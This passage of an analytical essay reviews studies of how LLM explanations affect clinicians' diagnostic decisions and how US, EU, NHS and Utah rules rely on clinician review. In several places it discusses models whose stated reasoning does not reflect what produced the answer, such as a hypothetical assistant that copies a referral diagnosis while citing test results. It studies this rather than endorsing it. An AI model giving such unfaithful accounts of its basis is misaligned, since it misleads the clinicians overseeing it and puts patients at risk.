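*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with vision on 207 picture-quiz questions. The model answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up. Physicians then found flaws in its reasoning for 35.5% of its correct answers. Most of the flaws concerned the image. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause.

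Even among newer models, those with the most accurate answers don't always give the best reasoning. On MedThink-Bench, OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, at 69.2%, but MedGemma 27B had the highest reasoning score despite an accuracy of only 38.4%. Length may explain part of this difference, because a longer rationale is more likely to include the required steps.

*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models reached correct diagnoses without gathering or citing all the evidence needed to support them. The paper's term for this, "hallucinated reasoning", is too strong because leaving out evidence is different from inventing it. DeepSeek V3, by contrast, often found the key evidence but missed the exact diagnosis.

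By contrast, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between scores for diagnosis and reasoning, across 3,033 responses from ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. This correlation doesn't rule out superficial pattern-matching, although the paper concludes that it does. A model could match a pattern, name the right disease and then write a textbook justification, which would earn high scores for both.

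### Why a high score cannot establish faithfulness

Suppose two assistants write the same paragraph for a patient in the chest-pain clinic. It correctly cites the raised troponin and abnormal ECG, mentions the alternatives and recommends same-day review. One assistant based its advice on those results. The other copied the diagnosis in the referral letter and would have given the same advice if the troponin had been normal. A grader who sees only the case and the paragraph must give both the same score, although only the first assistant's explanation is faithful. A longer checklist or a larger panel of physicians wouldn't help, because the difference isn't in the text. Detecting it requires an experiment on the model, such as ablation.

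A high score establishes that the text is medically sound enough to check a decision against. But a benchmark score is an average over other patients, so the physician still has to compare the text with this patient's troponin report and ECG.

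## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

Clinicians can make a mistake by following a well-argued explanation, or decide correctly by ignoring a poor one, so researchers also test how explanations affect decisions. In a typical experiment, clinicians work through cases with advice that is sometimes wrong, and researchers vary whether the advice includes an explanation. A useful explanation helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong. Higher average accuracy doesn't show that an explanation does this, because one that made clinicians follow the model blindly would also raise accuracy whenever the model was more accurate than they were.

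### What a convincing explanation should do to belief

Suppose the chest-pain clinic's assistant is right 73% of the time, and the physician has not yet formed a view of her own. She reads its explanation and finds it convincing. If a is the share of right recommendations that come with a convincing explanation, and b is the share of wrong ones that do, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{convincing}) = \frac{0.73\,a}{0.73\,a + 0.27\,b}$$

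If the assistant is equally persuasive whether its advice is right or wrong, a and b cancel out and the result is 73%, so the explanation should not change her confidence. If a convincing explanation is twice as likely for right advice as for wrong, the result is 1.46/1.73, or about 84%. The table shows 1,000 recommendations from an assistant whose explanations convince her 80% of the time when the advice is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong.

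| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing explanation | 584 | 108 | 84% |
| Unconvincing explanation | 146 | 162 | 47% |
| All recommendations | 730 | 270 | 73% |

These explanations also help when they don't convince the physician. Fewer than half of the recommendations in the second row are right, so the physician has good reason to look at the case again.

Explanations can be nearly useless for telling right advice from wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI read text explanations of its suggestions. They switched from a wrong first answer to a right suggestion 76.7% of the time, and from a right first answer to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time. If we treat switching as a sign that the explanation convinced them, then for advice that is right 73% of the time, a convincing explanation should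 raise confidence only to 74%. Studies that report only how often people follow right advice can't detect this problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised that rate from 69.9% to 74.6%, but cautions that this doesn't show people could tell right advice from wrong.

### Explanations that persuade either way

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 prescribing questions, students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, then divided them again after seeing GPT-4o's advice. About half the students also saw an explanation. GPT-4o had answered 73.4% of the question bank correctly, while the students averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test. The table shows the average number of points students gave the correct drug after seeing the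 advice.

| | No explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 |
| Advice wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |

Because the advice was right 73% of the time, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If the gain when advice was right and the loss when it was wrong did not change, explanations would lower average accuracy only for a model that was right less than 44% of the time.

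Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes its explanation from the case, without access to the correct answer, so its wrong explanations are as persuasive as its right ones. Nobody rated the explanations to check this. The researchers relied on how far the students moved their points. If a student puts probability p on the recommended drug beforehand, and the model's errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, her probability afterwards should be

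$$\frac{0.73\,p}{0.73\,p + 0.27\,(1-p)/4}$$

A student who starts at 30% should therefore end at 82%. If she ends higher, she is treating the model as more accurate than it is, and the same formula gives the accuracy that would justify her change. Without explanations, the students treated GPT-4o as 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong. Explanations raised these figures to 88.2% and 79.2%. Trust grew by similar amounts in both cases, which supports the argument that explanations are equally persuasive whether the model is right or wrong.

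However, the paper is too strict in counting any implied accuracy above 73% as over-reliance. A student who recognises the pharmacology in an explanation as correct has reason to trust that recommendation more than the average one. The paper's illustration also exaggerates the problem. It says that someone who moves from 30% to 85% is treating the model as about 85% accurate, but the formula gives 77%.

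Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only to less competent users. They estimate that this would gain 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 from showing explanations to everyone. But the 4.7 points apply only to the half of the students who would see explanations. Averaged over all students, the gain is under 2.5 points, so the selective policy appears to do worse than showing them to everyone.

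Members of the public show a similar pattern to the students, with larger effects. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training whether moles in photographs were melanoma or harmless. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an image classifier, which classified ten of them correctly. Everyone saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

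| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same numbers for the published version for the results that both it and the preprint report.

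Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain (7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction), because the classifier was right five times out of six. When it mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V gave reasons to support the wrong diagnosis, such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Few people without training can judge whether a slightly uneven mole is uneven enough to matter. Xu and colleagues note that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

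### Do doctors resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and typed as many as three possible diagnoses. When the classifier was wrong, its advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a firewall, and quotes Xu as saying that experts can evaluate an explanation against what they already know.

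This result is weaker evidence that physicians resist wrong advice than it seems. Without help, the physicians put the right disease first for only 11.5% of the images, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found a larger share of "deferential" participants among them. This comparison is fairer because both groups did the same task. But the researchers counted people as deferential if they were right only when the classifier was right, which includes people who ignored the classifier and got the difficult cases wrong.

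The physicians improved most with the bare prediction, by 25.8 points, and least with written explanations, by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation. They did in this sample, but the difference was not statistically significant. But written explanations gave the physicians a better idea of when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI.

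Another experiment found that written reasoning improved doctors' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis. One group worked without AI, and the other three received GPT-4's output in different formats, with any mistakes left in.

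| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The step-by-step group also did 7.2 points better than the group that saw one diagnosis with little explanation.

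Some of that advantage came from better advice rather than better explanations. The prompts changed GPT-4's answers as well as their format, so the step-by-step group received the right diagnosis in 16 cases and the bare-diagnosis group in 15. With 20 cases, one extra right answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues used a regression to control for whether GPT-4 was right, the step-by-step format still did better. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. This second analysis used fewer cases, so it could have missed a real benefit.

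Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice errors. The last column gives little support for this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, which is no better than with a bare diagnosis. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was flawed (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), so they apparently did not base their decisions on the quality of the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning did much better than the ranked list, but that may be mainly because the list did poorly.

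Another specialist study found a smaller gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with a plain AI prediction and 82.7% when it included an explanation. Of these, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations partly because of accuracy gains like this, but an average gain can hide losses on the cases where the AI is wrong.

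### When readers check the sources

An explanation can also include evidence for the clinician to examine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a dermatology assistant called CORA that retrieves and cites sources. They asked 46 physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

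CORA's answers were more often right when its sources supported them. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. When most of the physicians found at least one supporting source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. It follows that about 85% of CORA's right answers and about 46% of its wrong ones had support, a ratio of nearly two to one, close to that of the useful explanation in the Bayes example.

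The physicians responded strongly to this sign, which helped them when CORA was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Chanda and colleagues rightly call the 35% a key safety risk, but the physicians were not necessarily careless. Across the disagreements in the first column, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. A physician who knew only this would do best to switch every time, even though she would lose all 23 right answers. The physicians in the study lost 15 right answers and gained 93. To keep more of those 15, they would have needed some other way to tell when their own answer was right, such as noticing that a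 source did not apply to the patient.

The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show that the citations caused the switching. A physician who already found an answer plausible may also have judged its sources more generously.

### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* says that researchers first described it in aviation, and considers a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. In that study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and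 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

Explanations do not reliably prevent clinicians from being misled by a model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises the same study and cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained a significant number of errors.

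Qazi and colleagues tested how deliberately wrong advice affects physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, they gave six vignettes to 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Half the physicians could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician.

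Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included inserted errors scored 73.3% (an adjusted difference of 14 points). Only half of the second group's recommendations, those for three vignettes, contained errors. If each error affected only the score on its own vignette, the unadjusted drop on those three was about 23 points. Wrong advice clearly still lowered the scores of physicians who had taken the course. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

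Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this is the ordinary effect of misinformation. The objection is persuasive, because a physician who received a falsified laboratory report would also make more mistakes, and that would not show a bias towards laboratories. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice from the same source. To show that physicians trust machines too much, they would have needed another group that received the same errors from a different source, such as a colleague's note. They could also have measured whether physicians followed the advice more often than its track record justified, as Khanna and colleagues tried to do.

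A wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much under either description, but the remedy depends on which is correct. If physicians follow a usually reliable tool about as often as they should, the main way to reduce errors is to make the tool more accurate or give physicians better ways to check it. If they trust it too much, hospitals can also try to lower that trust.

In a second trial in 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested two possible safeguards: warnings, and colours that show the model's confidence. A general warning gives a physician the same reason to doubt every answer, so by itself it can't help her tell right advice from wrong. Colours could help her do this if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

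In a related test, Khanna and colleagues gave some students GPT-4o's top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. They conclude that showing uncertainty made explanations more harmful. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in this format and by 3.1 points when students saw a single recommendation. But the standard errors are large enough that this difference could easily be due to chance. Among students given wrong advice with an explanation, those who saw probabilities still put more points on the right drug (11.6) than those who saw a single recommendation (7.3).

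### Why the results differ

Expertise only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often than others do. Yet even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues found that explanations did the most harm to students who were above average in competence but below average in confidence. When the advice was wrong, explanations cut the points this group put on the right drug from 22.4 to 10.0. Students who were less competent but confident gained the most from explanations of right advice, at 14.9 points. This analysis was exploratory and some of the groups were small, but it suggests that hospitals can't protect good clinicians from wrong advice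 simply by encouraging them to be humble.

The task affects whether readers can check an explanation. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than solving the problem alone. A radiologist who reads that there is a mass in the left lobe of the liver can look for it on the scan. A student who reads that one drug is the better choice for a patient with high triglycerides can check the claim only if they already know the pharmacology, in which case they probably would not have needed the advice.

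Format can matter as much as content. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses often adopted the first one even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. Doctors normally write their own differential diagnoses to avoid settling on an answer too early, but a ready-made list may encourage them to do so.

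Whether explanations help overall also depends on how often the model is right. Written explanations helped lay people by 4.8 points more than the prediction alone when the classifier was right, and hurt them by 6.5 points more when it was wrong. With those effects, explanations improve accuracy overall if the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time. Studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about explanations because their models differ in accuracy, even if readers respond the same way.

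### Committing to a view first

If explanations can override clinicians' judgement, a hospital could ask them to record a diagnosis before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. Xu and colleagues recommend this order, and their data partly support it. The share of physicians who deferred fully to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its suggestion and written explanation first than when they decided first. But the order did not significantly affect the final accuracy of either the physicians or the lay participants.

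*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) directly tested the order in which physicians and AI analyze a case, using 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss cases. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while others answered first and could revise after seeing it. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the analysis first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

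For the final diagnosis and the next steps, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI gave its answer first, a significant difference. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may therefore not always be better. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little afterwards. However, GPT-4 alone scored 87% in Everett and colleagues' trial, so following its advice usually helped. The researchers did not insert wrong advice, so the trial provides little evidence about which order would better protect a patient when the model is wrong.

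Answering before seeing advice doesn't guarantee that clinicians will keep a correct answer. Khanna and colleagues' students all gave their own view before they saw any advice. When students had favoured the right drug and GPT-4o recommended a wrong one, they ended with an average of 35.7 points on the right drug if the advice came without an explanation, and 21.3 if it came with one. Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered first, and then gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

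The order in which the physician and the AI give their views can also influence the model. When physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial went first, they pasted their view into the system along with the case. The model was instructed to disregard that view when listing its own diagnoses. In a sample of these cases, its list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. As with hints in a prompt, the physician's answer sometimes influenced the model.

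A better arrangement would have the physician and the model assess the case without access to each other's answers. The software could then show both answers and point out where they differ. In the chest-pain clinic, the physician might record "heart attack" while the assistant, working only from the patient's results, suggests a clot in the lung. She could then look for the finding that distinguishes the two before either explanation has swayed her. If the two diagnoses agreed, she would know that the assistant had not simply copied hers.

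### Vignettes and live care

None of these experiments took place in live care. The participants read vignettes, answered exam questions or looked at images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by using simulated spoken consultations, in which the AI made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information. The paper notes that most randomized evidence comes from static vignettes or structured tasks.

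The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study had only a photograph, while a doctor in a clinic can ask about travel and medicines, feel the rash and arrange a biopsy. This information makes a wrong explanation easier to catch, but she may have less time to use it. Explanations could therefore be either more or less risky in practice than in the study.

Much of the AI advice in the experiments was also wrong: 17% of the classifier's predictions for lay people, about 27% of GPT-4o's recommendations to medical students, and half of those in the altered group of Qazi and colleagues' first trial. Clinicians may stop looking for mistakes if a hospital's model is wrong only once in a hundred cases. On the other hand, a physician in the chest-pain clinic who doubts the assistant's advice can repeat the troponin test in a few hours, an option that people answering a vignette don't have.

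## Legal requirements and clinician approval

Lawmakers also count on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. US law exempts some clinical software from medical-device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its advice. EU law will require many medical AI systems to give their users enough information to interpret the output and overrule it. Neither law specifies how faithful an explanation has to be.

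### The US exemption for reviewable advice

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and its maker may need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software functions that meet all four of these criteria:

1. The software does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
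2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency revised on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains how it interprets these criteria. The FDA commissioner said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A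 Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA did not ask for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

Under the first criterion, a single troponin result is medical information, but repeated measurements can count as a pattern. FDA's examples of devices include software that estimates the size of a heart attack from troponin readings over 24 hours. An assistant could therefore meet this criterion if it reads one troponin value but might not if it compares several, as doctors routinely do to see whether the level is rising.

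### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

To meet the third criterion, software should offer options, such as a list of treatments, rather than a specific directive. When only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. FDA could reverse this enforcement policy without a new law.

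Lists of options, which the guidance prefers, are not obviously safer than single answers. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list of five diagnoses. The guidance also doesn't specify who should decide that only one option is appropriate. If a language model always gives a single answer, the fact that it gave one doesn't show that only one option is appropriate.

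FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can benefit from the enforcement policy, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't.

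The chest-pain clinic's assistant would almost certainly be a device. FDA's list of devices includes software that uses reported ECG findings and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. A program that calculated the clinic's additive score would probably be a device too, even though its whole rule is visible. Software doesn't qualify for the exemption if its users have no time to read its explanation, however good that explanation is.

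### What counts as showing the basis

For less urgent decisions, FDA (2026) recommends that developers provide four kinds of information, though it accepts other approaches that achieve the same result:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated it, including the data and the study results;
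- relevant details of the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one example that passes, a program lists treatments for kidney failure. It identifies the guideline it uses, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and reports any expected information missing from the record.

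A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not meet the requirement because clinicians can't see exactly which inputs it considers, whether the developers validated it on independent data, or which variables most influenced its recommendations. It fails even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, its labelling states its purpose and summarises its performance, and nobody needs to use it in a hurry. Another program, which ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, fails because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient.

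### Would a language model's explanation qualify?

The guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, in a list of methods a developer might describe. It never mentions language models or chain of thought, so readers have to infer from the examples how it applies to either.

FDA's recommendations include a validation summary, like the one the mammogram program had, but the summary would not be enough by itself. It describes performance across other patients, so a clinician can't tell from it why this patient received this advice.

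Citations come closer, especially if the assistant links to the guideline passage and shows how the patient meets its conditions. The depression example suggests that a link to an abstract is not enough when the advice depends on the full study. FDA also refers to the studies and data "relied upon", but the guidance does not address citations that a program adds after the model has answered, when the model did not rely on those sources.

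A chain of thought could provide some of the patient-specific information, such as how a patient's findings match the guideline and whether a test result is still pending. However, the mammogram example also requires information about the variables that influenced the recommendation, and a chain of thought can leave out the hint or finding that changed the answer. FDA does not ask developers to run an experiment to check for such omissions. It says that some developers may need to run usability tests, but those would show whether clinicians understand the text, and clinicians could understand an unfaithful explanation.

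The best case for exemption would therefore combine all three with a clear list of inputs and involve a decision that isn't urgent. A rule-based system such as MedDEx fits the guidance more easily than a chat assistant, because its trace shows how the rules applied to the patient. A chat assistant accepts almost any text, so its developer can hardly list the inputs it requires. It may also give different reasons when the clinician asks again. The guidance doesn't cover that problem, and it doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify what share of errors reviewers must catch.

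Exempt software also needs no FDA review before sale, so the developer is usually the first to judge whether its own explanation is good enough.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that organisations deploying them, such as hospitals, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that people can oversee their use. Whoever oversees a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system.

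These articles don't clearly require an account of what caused each output. A developer could argue that good instructions, a measured error rate and an easy way to reject the advice are enough to comply. A stricter reading is also possible, because a clinician can hardly interpret an output correctly if the reasons given for it are misleading.

A medical system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety laws, including medical devices that need an outside assessment. Annex III lists specific uses, including emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, covers only systems in Annex III.

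| Duty or right | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Listed uses, such as emergency triage (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Most uses in Annex III | Not postponed |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, sets the dates for Articles 13 and 14. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It delays the duties for medical devices by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

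The amendment may also reduce those duties. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where developers can follow medical-device law instead of particular requirements of the Act, including those in Articles 13 and 14. It can allow this only if device law protects people at least as well.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A developer could start selling a triage device in July 2028 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting Articles 13 and 14. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, since the new model could give different advice for the same patient. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, and this deadline may cover many public hospitals.

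The chest-pain clinic's assistant might fall under both annexes, as a medical device and as an emergency triage system. The amendment specifies which assessment procedure the developer should follow in that case. But the article on dates does not state which deadline applies, so a cautious developer would prepare for December 2027.

### Patients' rights to an explanation

Under Article 86, people can ask the deploying organisation to explain the AI system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a patient sent home by an emergency triage system could ask the hospital for this explanation. The article does not apply to a treatment plan from a device covered only by Annex I.

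The hospital might answer that the assistant rated the patient as low-risk because of a normal troponin, and that the nurse agreed. This describes the assistant's role, but the stated reason may not be what led to the rating. Patients may also be unable to use the right before December 2027, because the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself.

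Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, people have a separate right to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and can usually demand human review. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually used, in terms the person can understand. The court suggested that describing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to what the physician asked the clinic's assistant. This right usually doesn't apply when a clinician genuinely considers the advice before deciding. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU is still negotiating changes to the GDPR.

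### A proposal for NHS safety files

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, which records what could go wrong and how to control it, and a safety case, which argues that the remaining risks are acceptable. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, argues that these standards suit software that always gives the same output for the same input, and proposes adding evidence from explanations at five points:

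1. While identifying hazards, developers would use feature attributions averaged over many patients to look for bias and unexpected dependencies.
2. During testing, they would examine explanations of single cases and change inputs to see how the output responds.
3. In the clinical evaluation, clinicians would judge whether they can understand and use the explanations.
4. Before release, the safety case would summarise this evidence.
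5. After release, staff would monitor whether the explanations change over time.

This is a proposal by one independent researcher, not an NHS requirement. Its worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system, so there is no evidence yet that the proposal makes care safer.

The plan is fairly practical because it uses documents that hospitals already keep. Its weakness is that its evidence for language models includes attention visualisations and chain-of-thought summaries, neither of which reliably shows what caused an answer. A safety file could therefore contain pages of plausible reasons and still miss dangerous behaviour. The input changes in the second step are more useful. For the chest-pain assistant, the file could record how often the advice changed when testers replaced a raised troponin result with a normal one, or added a misleading referral letter.

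### Staged approval in Utah

Regulators can also require a clinician to approve what a model does, whether or not its output comes with an explanation. Utah is testing this approach with prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2026, the state approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. An earlier agreement allowed the company Doctronic to automate routine prescription renewals.

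The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. The physician then reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and checks a weekly sample from then on. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

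Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the AI's outputs. The company must also follow federal law, and the FDA's exemption doesn't cover software that gives recommendations to patients.

The short list limits how much harm a mistake can do. For example, the AI can't prescribe oral isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Advance approval can stop a wrong prescription from reaching the patient if the physician notices the error. With later review, the patient may already have started treatment by the time the physician finds the error. All three controls work even if the AI's explanations are unfaithful, because the physician can compare the prescription directly with the patient's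 answers.

### What the reviews could miss

Suppose a share p of prescriptions contains a serious error, and the physician recognises a share s of the errors she reads. The chance that she finds none in n randomly chosen prescriptions is

$$P(\text{none found}) = (1 - ps)^n$$

The table assumes the physician recognises every error (s = 1). For the last row, suppose Nolla treats 200 new patients a week and she checks 20 of them. In 50 weeks she would check 1,000 of 10,000 prescriptions.

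| Prescriptions reviewed | Chance of finding no serious error if 1 in 100 has one | If 1 in 1,000 has one | If 1 in 10,000 has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| First 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 from weekly samples | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

The reviews would therefore almost certainly reveal a common problem, but they could easily miss a rare one. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about ten patients would receive a seriously wrong prescription during those 50 weeks, and on average nine of them would fall outside the sample. The physician would have a 37% chance of seeing none of these errors. If she recognised only 70% of the errors she read, her chance of catching none would be 50%.

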